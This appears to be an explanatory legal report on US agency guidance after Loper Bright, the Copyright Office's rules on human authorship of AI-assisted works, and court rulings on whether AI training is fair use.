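Judges used to defer much more strongly to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, under a rule from a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), reasoning that the APA leaves questions of law to the courts and that an ambiguous statute, like any other, has a best reading. *Skidmore* respect survived, as did earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under the *Chevron* rule. Congress can still give an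 agency discretion by statute, and judges must then respect the agency's choices within the limits of that grant.

Guidance lost less than regulations did when *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. The Court had already held in 2000, in a case about deputy sheriffs' time off, that opinion letters, manuals and similar documents get only *Skidmore* respect. Regulations got more deference, which gave agencies one reason to go through notice and comment. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, predicted before *Loper Bright* that agencies would rely more on guidance if *Chevron* fell. This is plausible where an agency wanted a regulation mainly to win deference. But regulations still bind companies, so guidance can't replace them when an agency needs to compel compliance.

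An agency is still in a stronger position when it interprets its own regulation than when it interprets a statute. The Supreme Court case *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) involved a Vietnam veteran who won disability benefits after reopening his claim in 2006. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused to backdate them to his first application in 1982, and the dispute was over the meaning of "relevant" in a department regulation. An appeals court found both sides' readings reasonable, so it accepted the department's.

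The justices sent the case back. They kept deference to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but only where a regulation is still ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary tool of interpretation. Justice Kagan gave the example of the airport rule on liquids and gels, which leaves unclear whether it covers a jar of truffle pâté. Even then, the agency's reading must be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise and not take people by unfair surprise. Since *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, an agency with detailed regulations on a subject has more room to interpret than one that works straight from a statute, as most agencies dealing with AI do.

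In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp* (2025), the Supreme Court dealt with a lawsuit between private parties. A chiropractic practice sued a healthcare company, on behalf of itself and other recipients, over faxes that a subsidiary sent in 2009 and 2010. A 1991 statute bans unsolicited fax advertisements without an opt-out notice and sets damages of at least $500 per fax. In 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the statute, ruled that it did not cover faxes received through online services. The trial judge treated this ruling as binding, which reduced the case to 12 faxes and $6,000 in damages.

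The justices reversed, six to three. They held that a trial judge must decide independently what a statute means, while giving the agency's view "appropriate respect", unless Congress has provided otherwise, as it did in the Clean Air Act. The Court had left the same question undecided six years earlier, in a 2019 case. The statute also restricts calls that use an artificial voice, and the FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A company sued over AI calls can now ask the judge to disagree with the FCC.

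Andy Mergen, quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024), expected instability for "industries that rely on clear signals from the regulators". Justice Kagan had defended deference at the *Loper Bright* hearing by saying that "agencies know things that courts do not". Fitzhenry and Canaparo (2025) of the conservative Heritage Foundation reply in *Judicial Humility and Reticence in Administrative Law* that experts can teach what they know. Agency staff already explain their reasoning to political appointees with little technical training and, through published guidance, to everyone else, so they can explain it to a judge. This is a good answer for disputes that reach court, and it means well-argued guidance still has some value there.

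### Where no court gets involved

Most guidance never comes before a judge. A company deciding whether to defy it weighs the cost of complying against the legal fees, the delay, the damage to its relations with the agency and the risk of losing. *Loper Bright* mainly reduced the risk of losing, and a better chance of winning a lawsuit in three years is worth little to a company that needs an approval this year.

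An agency can also avoid a court ruling. It can exempt an applicant who threatens to sue while keeping the guidance in place for everyone else, or settle an investigation before a court rules on the legal theory behind it.

The recent rulings weaken permissive guidance more than strict guidance. Strict guidance keeps most of its influence, because a company that defies it risks a fight with the agency. Permissive guidance now protects companies less, because people who object to what it allows can sometimes sue the company directly, and the judge may reject the agency's reading. At $500 per fax, a company that sent 10,000 faxes in reliance on a lenient ruling could owe $5 million if a court read the statute differently. McKesson had not relied on the FCC's ruling, which came about nine years after its last fax, but the justices did not limit their holding to cases without such reliance.

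### Attempts to control guidance

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must report new rules to Congress, which can cancel them with a resolution that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Act defines a rule broadly enough to include much guidance. In 2018 Congress used it to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on car loans from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had never reported the bulletin as a rule. But the president can veto the resolution, so the Act is of little use against guidance that the current administration wants to keep.

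Presidents have reversed one another's executive orders on agency guidance. In October 2019, Trump ordered agencies to adopt regulations on how they issue guidance and to put their guidance documents in searchable databases. Thirty-two departments and agencies issued such regulations, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. Biden revoked the order on his first day in office and told agencies to rescind the regulations. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

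The Transportation Department adopted guidance procedures in 2019, removed them in April 2021 and restored them, with additions, in *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which took effect on 27 May 2026. They apply throughout the department, including at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees the safety of driverless cars. A guidance document must now carry a prominent statement that it does not have the force of law. Its drafters must avoid words such as "must" and "shall" unless describing an existing legal duty or addressing the department's own staff, and where appropriate they must describe several ways to comply. Anyone can petition the agency to withdraw a document, and the agency should answer within 90 days. Enforcement lawyers may not use a company's failure to follow guidance as proof that it broke the law.

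The Transportation Department accepts that voluntary guidance can cost companies money when they change what they do to conform to it, so its staff must try in good faith to estimate the cost. Significant guidance needs the Secretary's approval and a review by the White House's regulatory office. The public then gets at least 30 days to comment, unless the department finds good cause to skip that step. Guidance can count as significant if it raises novel legal or policy issues, so much of the guidance on a new technology would probably qualify.

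These steps make guidance slower and therefore less attractive, but the department has also made binding regulations harder to issue. For each significant new regulation, it must identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke. Opponents of a proposed rule that would cost the economy $500 million a year can obtain a formal hearing, with cross-examination of witnesses, when important facts are in dispute. Guidance below the threshold needs little more than a legal review, which gives officials a reason to issue several modest documents instead of one ambitious one.

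The department has also limited what its lawyers can obtain through settlements. They should get the General Counsel's approval for a consent order with commitments beyond what the law requires, and should not use one to impose new duties on companies that did not sign it. A company facing an enforcement action can complain to the General Counsel that staff broke these procedures. The General Counsel can decline to review the complaint, or can remove the enforcement team, exclude evidence or restart the case. The department dropped a proposed right of appeal to the Secretary. The guidance procedures generally do not cover a warning letter to one company about its own conduct, although competitors may learn as much from it as from a published policy.

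## How did the Copyright Office come to decide when AI-made work is protected?

The Copyright Office, a part of the Library of Congress with about 450 staff, has answered most of the practical questions about copyright in AI-made work through a manual, a policy statement and a report. None of these documents is binding, but the Office controls registration.

Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, without registration. But the owner of an American work usually can't sue an infringer until the Office has registered the work or refused to. An owner who registers before the infringement can also seek attorney's fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, and a registration certificate counts as initial evidence that the copyright is valid. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026), filed when Thaler asked the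 Supreme Court to hear his case, describes these benefits. The Copyright Act tells the Office to refuse any claim to material that copyright doesn't cover, so examiners must decide whether AI-made material qualifies even if no court has ruled on the question.

### A rule older than the technology

In an annual report published in 1966, the Copyright Office told Congress that the crucial question about a work made with a computer was whether a person was basically the author, with the computer "merely being an assisting instrument". In 1973 it wrote a requirement of human origin into the first edition of the Compendium, its manual for examiners. The current edition, from 2021, gives examples of what the Office won't register, including works by animals and works that a machine produces automatically without creative input from a person.

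Thaler set out to test this rule. On 19 May 2019 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture made by a system he had built and named the Creativity Machine, and wrote on the form that the machine had created it autonomously. After the Office refused, he made both of the requests for reconsideration it allows. Each time he agreed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship" but argued that the requirement itself was unlawful. The Review Board, the Office's final level of appeal, rejected the second request on 14 February 2022.

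### *Zarya of the Dawn* and the 2023 guidance

Other applicants had done more of the work themselves. Kristina Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without disclosing that its pictures came from Midjourney, a service that generates images from written descriptions called prompts. When the Office found out, it began to cancel the registration. Kashtanova said that making the pictures had taken "hundreds or thousands" of prompts, by trial and error.

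On 21 February 2023 the Office decided that Kashtanova had written the book's text and had creatively selected and arranged the images alongside it, but had not authored the images. It issued a new registration for Kashtanova's own contributions, and accepted that edits to individual images could also qualify for protection. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a later dispute, describes the episode.

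On 16 March 2023, just over three weeks after that decision, the Office published general guidance. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), some applicants had named AI systems as authors or co-authors, while others had mentioned an AI product in the title or acknowledgments without disclosing the AI material. The Office called the document a statement of policy, so it did not have to take comments first. It asked the public for comments that August, five months after it started applying the guidance.

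The U.S. Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments from every state and 67 countries, including some from a class of middle school students. About half dealt with whether AI output can have copyright. The vast majority of commenters thought existing law was adequate and that copyright doesn't cover material generated wholly by AI, but they disagreed about how much a person has to contribute for a work to be protected. The Office published its conclusions in January 2025 in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

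The Office recommended no change in the law. It in effect told Congress that the Copyright Act, as the Office reads it, is already enough to settle questions case by case. That may well be right, but it also leaves the Office deciding the cases.

### The test for human authorship

The Office's test relies heavily on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. A lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The justices found that Sarony was the author because the finished picture showed his decisions about Wilde's pose, the costume and draperies, and the light.

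Later courts applied similar reasoning to people who had others do the work, asking whether the person had supplied only an idea or had controlled how it was expressed. A woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the program. A man who assembled maps and directed a printing firm in specific detail could be the author of the combined map, because the firm only had to carry out his instructions.

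The Office treats prompts as ideas, which copyright does not protect. Its 2023 guidance compares them to instructions to a commissioned artist and gives the example of asking for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and the style, but the system chooses the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. In its 2025 report, the Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors, "[b]ased on the functioning of current generally available technology".

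| What the person contributed | What copyright covers |
| --- | --- |
| Prompts and nothing else | Nothing, given the technology of January 2025 |
| Their own writing or drawing, still perceptible in the output | That writing or drawing |
| A creative selection or arrangement of AI material | The selection or arrangement, but not the AI material in it |
| Creative edits to AI material | The edits |
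| A work in which AI only assisted | The person's work, as if they had used any other tool |

An applicant must also disclaim, or exclude from the claim, any AI material that makes up more than a trivial ("de minimis") part of the work. The same rule covers old novels and borrowed recordings, so someone who adds an introduction and illustrations to a novel whose copyright has expired can register the additions but must exclude the novel. A brief statement on the form is enough, and the applicant doesn't have to list every tool or work out percentages.

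### What the D.C. Circuit decided, and what it left open

Thaler sued over the refusal and lost, first in the district court in 2023 and then in the D.C. Circuit on 18 March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The defendant, Shira Perlmutter, runs the Office as Register of Copyrights. She has kept her post under a court order while she contests her firing, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*.

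The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", so Judge Millett, writing for all three judges, inferred the word's meaning from the Act's other provisions. Those provisions imply that authors can own property, because a copyright belongs to its author as soon as the work exists. They also imply that authors die, because a copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and that authors may leave a widow, widower or children with rights under the Act. Authors have nationalities and signatures, and they form intentions when planning a joint work. The Act's references to machines describe them as tools. Millett did not make any one of these features a condition of authorship, noting that married women in the nineteenth century were authors even though the law barred them from owning copyrights. But she concluded that the provisions as a whole make sense only if authors are human.

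Thaler's main textual argument in reply was that the Act already allows nonhuman authors, since a company counts as the author of what its employees create. Millett answered that the Act says only that the employer is "considered" the author. The company gets rights that began with a human creator.

Millett also used the Office's history as evidence of what Congress meant, though after *Loper Bright* she did not defer to the Office's reading. The Office had adopted that reading in its staff manual, the Compendium, before 1976, and a commission that Congress set up in 1974 to study new technology had likewise treated computers as tools. She inferred that Congress meant the same thing when it used the word "author" in the 1976 Act. She even described the Compendium as a publication of the Office's regulations, although the government's own lawyers call it guidance. After *Loper Bright*, an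 agency can evidently have more influence if it states its view before Congress legislates.

The court did not decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for it to be protected. Millett noted that the Office had refused to register the images in *Zarya of the Dawn* and that some, including the Motion Picture Association, disagreed with where the Office drew the line. She called those disagreements "neither here nor there" because Thaler had named a machine as the only author.

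Millett left open whether Congress could grant copyright to machines by statute. The Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of "Authors", and if that word means only people, Congress could not. She quoted John Roberts, who sat on the same court before he became chief justice, as saying that when a judge needn't decide more, "it is necessary not to decide more".

Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. He first made this argument in the district court, after telling the Office that the machine had worked alone, and the judge held that he had given it up. The D.C. Circuit would not consider it because his opening brief on appeal gave it only one sentence. Thaler had chosen his facts to force a ruling on machine authorship, and he got one, but those facts made the case nearly useless to artists who use AI as part of their work.

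Millett wrote that if people someday build machines like Data, the android in *Star Trek*, there would be "time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to respond. She said Thaler's policy arguments should also go to those two bodies.

The full appeals court declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and Thaler asked the Supreme Court to review it in October. The Department of Justice opposed review in January 2026, partly because the ruling was so narrow. Its lawyers wrote that Thaler had "expressly disavowed" any creative control over the picture, so the case raised no question about how much human input is enough. They also wrote that no other appeals court had reached the result he wanted. The justices declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as they had in 2023 with a similar petition from Thaler about whether an AI system can be an inventor under patent law.

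When the appeals court ruled, Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) quoted a commentator, Ghosh, on how hard it is to tell how much a user's prompt contributes to the output: "How do you determine it, and who determines it?" After the denial, the Office's examiners still made that determination.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The most developed dispute about human contribution concerns *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image that won Jason Allen a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen applied to register it on 21 September that year, named himself as the only author and did not mention AI. The win had made national news, so the examiner already knew he had used Midjourney and asked him how.

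Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney returned a grid of four images. He picked one, used a "variations" feature to get four more in a similar style and composition, and chose one of those. He then enlarged it, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it again with a program called Gigapixel AI. He wouldn't reveal the prompts, saying that could be like explaining a magic trick, but he described them in general terms as covering things such as subject, tone, colors and composition.

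The Office first concluded that Allen had not authored the image that came out of Midjourney, because his prompts supplied ideas and the software determined how to express them. His hundreds of attempts didn't help him, because copyright doesn't protect effort as such, and the Office thought that needing so many showed how little control he had.

The U.S. Copyright Office drew its evidence largely from Midjourney's instructions to users, in which the company warned that the system did not understand grammar or words as people do. A request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake, and the software would randomize whatever the user left out. The Office also pointed to the prompt "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green pitchers that differed in shape, shade and the color of the owl's eyes.

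The examiner accepted that Allen's own changes had added "new creative authorship" to the final picture, and offered to consider registering that contribution if he limited his claim to it. The Office considered the limit necessary because the Midjourney image was far more than a trivial part of the picture. The figures, poses, composition and lighting were nearly identical before and after the retouching.

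Allen declined, and the Office refused the whole claim. It also denied both of his requests for reconsideration, but repeated that he could file a new application explaining why his edits were creative enough. In 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado.

Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. Photographers get copyright in lucky shots, and courts don't ask how much of a picture was due to chance. He also relies on a 1951 appeals ruling about engravings, in which the judges remarked that if a clap of thunder jolts an engraver's hand, the engraver can adopt the accidental result and claim copyright in it. The government replies that the slip was still the engraver's own work, and that photographers don't get copyright in everything their cameras capture. Allen concedes that picking up a shell on a beach may not make it his.

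The Office's argument about a single prompt is strong, because if the same words can produce twelve different pitchers, they don't determine how any one pitcher looks. Its account of Allen's whole process is weaker. The government says that at each stage he could only accept an entire image or reject it and try again, but by its own description of the facts, the variations feature started from an image he had chosen and kept its general style and composition, which let him loosely steer the result. Whether that amounts to authorship is hard to judge because Allen withheld his prompts from the record. The government also says the case concerns only the tools Allen had, not image models released since early 2025 that let users revise a picture step by step.

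### Who reviews the Office's judgment?

Allen's chances depend partly on how closely the judge may review the Office's decision. The government accepts that after *Loper Bright* the meaning of "author" is for the judge to decide. But it argues that the meaning is settled and that the Office only applied it to the facts of one picture. Courts review that kind of decision under the APA's "arbitrary and capricious" test, which the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado, has called "very deferential". The judge could reject the decision if, for example, the Office had ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted the evidence, but not merely because he would have decided otherwise.

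Allen says the dispute is about law. In passages that the government quotes from his motion, he argues that the Act contains no human authorship requirement and that the Office "invent[ed] a new standard that defies the Act". He says it turned "musings" in its annual report for 1965 into a legal requirement. If he is right, the judge owes the Office no deference. The government answers that the report only restated the standard that courts had used since the case over Sarony's photograph.

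The line between law and fact is less clear here than the government suggests. How Midjourney handled prompts in 2022 is a question of fact, and the Office has studied it. But the conclusion that prompting such tools can never by itself amount to authorship applies to millions of users, and it looks more like an interpretation of the word "author" than a finding about one man's picture. The government also cites a 1983 appeals court ruling that courts defer to the Register even "in the interpretation of the law", which is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*.

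Judge William Martinez had not ruled by June 2026, and no decision appears to have come since. He could uphold the refusal narrowly by finding that an applicant who hides his prompts can't show that they controlled the image. An artist who kept and disclosed detailed prompts would then know little more about whether their work is protected. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the judge can't order the Office to register the picture and can only send the application back for reconsideration.

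### Why applicants follow the guidance

Most applicants who use AI don't dispute the Office's decisions. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works that included AI-generated material. *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026) reported that the number had passed 6,000 by 21 April 2026. Three weeks later, Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee that the total was more than 7,000 and that the Office planned to issue more guidance on disclaimers later that year (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

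These numbers count claims in which the applicant disclaimed the AI material, so they measure how many people have followed the guidance. They don't show that copyright covers 7,000 works of AI art. They are also small next to the 415,780 registrations the Office issued in the 2025 fiscal year alone (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025). Part of the growth must come from wider use of AI, and part may come from more applicants learning that they have to disclose it.

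A novelist who used AI to illustrate a few pages gives up almost nothing of value at the time by disclaiming those illustrations, and receives a registration certificate that helps in any lawsuit over the text. Kent Keirsey, a technologist who uses generative AI in his art, describes registering his work in Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026).

The offer was much worse for Allen. The disclaimer is easy to fill out, as the government says, but a registration limited to his retouching would be little use against someone selling prints of the picture, because most of what they copied would be the part he had disclaimed. Refusing the offer has hurt him too. More than four years after he applied, he has no certificate and so no presumption that his copyright is valid. He can still sue someone who copies the picture, since the Act allows a suit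 after a refusal, and he could ask the judge in that suit to rule that he is the author. But unless he registers before the copying starts, he generally can't get statutory damages or attorney's fees, and few infringement suits over a single image are worth bringing without them.

The Office can't check most of what applicants tell it. It learned about Allen's use of Midjourney from the press, and an applicant who attracts less attention can leave AI off the form and probably get an unrestricted certificate. The omission becomes a risk if the owner sues, because the other side's lawyers can ask how the work was made. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. A defendant accused of copying an undisclosed AI image would have good reason to make the same argument.

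## Why has the Copyright Office not settled whether AI training is legal?

Developers don't need the Copyright Office's approval to train a model, so its views on training affect them only if a judge finds those views convincing. Copyright applicants do follow its views on AI authorship, because it can refuse to register their works. The Office also runs a small-claims board that can decide infringement disputes, but the board can award no more than $30,000 and defendants can opt out.

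The main legal question is whether training is fair use. To train a language model, a developer collects copies of books, articles and other text, and usually makes more copies while cleaning and sorting them. Copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless an exception applies. The Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors when a defendant claims fair use:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it
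- the nature of the work, since novels get stronger protection than factual writing
- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The Act gives no formula for combining them, so the outcome depends on the evidence about a particular product and market.

### The Office's report on training

On 9 May 2025 the Office released a "pre-publication version" of its report on training, the third part of its study of AI and copyright. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* lists the report's three subjects as fair use, licensing and the copying involved in training.

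The Office concluded that some training is fair use and some isn't. Noncommercial research is likely to be fair if the model can't reproduce the works it learned from. Copying vast numbers of works to make commercial content that competes with them "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the company got the works illegally. Many cases fall in between. The Office also thought that copying without a license should count against developers where they could have bought one, and it advised letting the licensing market develop without government intervention.

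The Office's most disputed conclusion was about the fourth fair use factor. Courts usually look for lost licensing fees and for sales lost because people take the copy instead of the original. The Office added market dilution, the idea that a model can produce so many romance novels, for example, that human authors sell fewer, even if none of the generated novels copies theirs. It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory".

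The Copyright Office's report on AI training is not binding. Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training* calls its weight unclear but expects it to have some persuasive authority in the lawsuits over training. Under *Skidmore*, the report's long study and detailed reasoning should help it, but its unfinished status doesn't. The Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, the day before the release and dismissed Perlmutter less than 24 hours after it. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025), written that July, found no final version and doubted whether the report would become Office policy.

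The Justice Department then took the opposite position. On 1 September 2026, in the copyright cases against OpenAI, it filed a statement of interest, a document giving the government's view in someone else's lawsuit. Its lawyers argued that training is fair use and called dilution a "deeply flawed" theory, according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that they also warned that "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. Eight months earlier, the department had defended the Office's reading of "author" against Thaler at the Supreme Court. Judges now have two conflicting government views on training and don't have to defer to either.

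### A search tool that competed with its source

The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered an unusual product, a legal search engine built by Ross Intelligence. It answered plain-language questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. The software needed examples to learn which passages answered which questions.

Ross asked for a license to use Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused, so Ross bought about 25,000 training memos from a third party, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The memo writers took thousands of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. The passage graded "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked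 to the headnote, so Ross's software was learning from the work of Westlaw's editors.

Judge Stephanos Bibas largely left the dispute between Thomson Reuters and Ross for a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he reversed himself and held that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. According to Klehr's *In a First of Its Kind Ruling a Delaware Federal Court Rejects*, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market favored Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the headnotes and the amount copied favored Ross. Bibas gave the effect on the market the most weight, and counted harm to a possible market for licensing AI training data. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) reports that he let Ross appeal before trial because he considered the questions "hard under existing precedent".

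The Third Circuit upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had copied Thomson Reuters's material for a very similar purpose to compete with it, and had run advertisements comparing its platform with Westlaw. She also noted that Ross's software was not generative, because it only returned existing text.

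Those facts make the ruling hard to apply to a chatbot. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are also less creative than the books and articles in the larger cases. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the Third Circuit as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, but Montgomery-Reeves summarized the holding in terms of direct competition and similar purpose. Still, lawyers expect litigants in the generative AI cases to test her reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

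### Two rulings in two days

The leading decisions on generative AI came from two judges on the same federal court in northern California. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on 23 June 2025, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate websites.

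Judge William Alsup held that training was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic had bought. But keeping the pirated books as a permanent library, whether or not the company meant to train on them, was not fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) calls this a somewhat nuanced path. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said that would be a different case.

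Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* two days later. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over the training of its Llama models, for which it had also taken books from pirate sites. Chhabria treated those downloads as part of the training, whereas Alsup had judged them separately. He found the use highly transformative, so the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026).

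The authors who sued Meta argued that Llama could reproduce passages from their books, but the evidence showed that it would repeat no more than about 50 words. They also claimed lost licensing fees for training, which Judge Chhabria rejected as circular because anyone who makes fair use of a work avoids paying for it. He thought they could have won with evidence of market dilution, which they had barely mentioned. He granted Meta summary judgment, a win without a trial, but wrote that in many circumstances training on protected works without permission would be illegal. The decision covers only the thirteen authors who sued.

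| Case | What the developer copied | Result on training | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* | Headnotes, to train a rival search tool | Not fair use | The tool generated no text |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | Purchased and pirated books, to train Claude | Fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not | No claim that Claude reproduced the books |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | Pirated books, to train Llama | Fair use | No evidence of market harm |

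### Does AI output dilute the market for human work?

Alsup and Chhabria disagreed openly about dilution. Alsup thought the authors' complaint was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works, a harm he thought copyright law does not prevent. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time. He expected the damage to vary. AI-generated mysteries, for example, would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might keep a new writer from finding readers.

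The Copyright Act's text gives Chhabria and the Office some support, because the fourth factor refers to the effect on a work's market or value without saying how that effect must come about. The Justice Department objects that the harm comes from works that do not infringe any copyright. Copyright has never given a mystery writer the right to stop others from writing mysteries. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, adds in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative harms to a whole group.

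Sag's point makes causation hard to prove. A model trained on a million novels would write romance about as well without any one author's four books, so that author can hardly show that copying them caused the flood. Large publishers and authors suing as a class can make the argument more easily because their works make up more of the training data.

No appeals court appears to have accepted or rejected the theory. Alsup rejected it, and Chhabria endorsed it in a case where it did not change the result. The Third Circuit had little reason to settle it, since Ross's software generated no text that could flood a market. The day after the Third Circuit ruled, Law360's *IP Notebook* called the theory "unsettled".

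The next major decision will probably come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including suits by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Stein can treat the Copyright Office's report much like one of these briefs, and he is free to find another more persuasive.

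### Settlements and licenses in place of a rule

Developers and copyright owners have meanwhile made their own arrangements. The largest followed *Bartz*, where Alsup had left the pirated library for trial and let owners of the books sue as a class. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. If it had lost, it could in theory have owed more than $70 billion, because the law allows up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. Mills reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

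Mills also calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Alsup had held the training lawful and Anthropic was paying for how it got the books. The settlement covers only past conduct and sets no rule for future models. It also ended the case before the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, could review Alsup's ruling on training. The Office's control of registration still mattered, because the class included only books registered in time.

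Licenses influence the law more directly. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein, decided in 1994 that the oil company Texaco could not rely on fair use when its scientists photocopied journal articles. One reason was that publishers already had a workable way to sell photocopying licenses, so the copying cost them fees. If that reasoning applies to training, every license a developer signs helps show that a market exists, which makes unlicensed copying harder to defend.

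In the OpenAI cases, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that robust licensing markets for training exist. On the other side, Sag argued that licenses bought for access to material, or to avoid a lawsuit, don't establish a broader market, and that nobody could license content on the scale of the internet. Sag's first point has some merit. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, lets it show articles in ChatGPT's answers as well as use them to improve its products, so the price doesn't measure what training alone is worth. His second point is weaker as a defense for copying books and newspapers, because their publishers are easy to find.

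Private deals also favor copyright owners who are large enough to negotiate or who can join a class action. A blogger whose posts are in the same training data usually has no copyright registration or lawyer. The deals haven't ended the lawsuits either. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, three months after the settlement was approved.

### What a split between appeals courts would change

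Appeals courts could come into conflict within a year or two. An appeal of Stein's decision would go to the Second Circuit. In California, music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and an appeal there would go to the Ninth Circuit. Anthropic says it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that users are responsible when Claude reproduces them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The judge called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing on 30 October, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports.

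If the Second Circuit ruled against OpenAI and the Ninth ruled for Anthropic, a developer could not easily follow both rulings, because it trains a model once and sells it everywhere. Copyright owners would sue in New York whenever they could, and developers with business there would have to buy licenses or risk damages. The strictest appeals court would therefore set the rule for the whole country until the Supreme Court stepped in. If that appeals court also accepted market dilution as a harm, developers would need economic evidence for each market, since the effect on romance novels may differ from the effect on news or poetry.

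The Supreme Court may get a chance to rule sooner. On 2 December 2026 the Third Circuit refused to rehear Ross's case, and the company's lawyers plan to ask the justices to review it, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026). Ross generally has 90 days to file. The justices could wait for a generative AI case, which would raise the question most developers care about. If they take Ross's case, they could uphold the ruling simply because Ross copied a competitor's material to build a rival product. Judge Stein would then still have to decide whether dilution counts.

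## What happened when privacy was left to the FTC and to narrow rulings?

Judges in the AI training cases have a copyright statute to interpret, but Congress has passed no general privacy law. It has passed laws only for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, credit reports and information about children online, so the FTC has policed most other uses of personal data under its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Privacy from the police depends on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Judges apply it one case at a time, and no agency is in charge of it.

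### Rules made out of settlements

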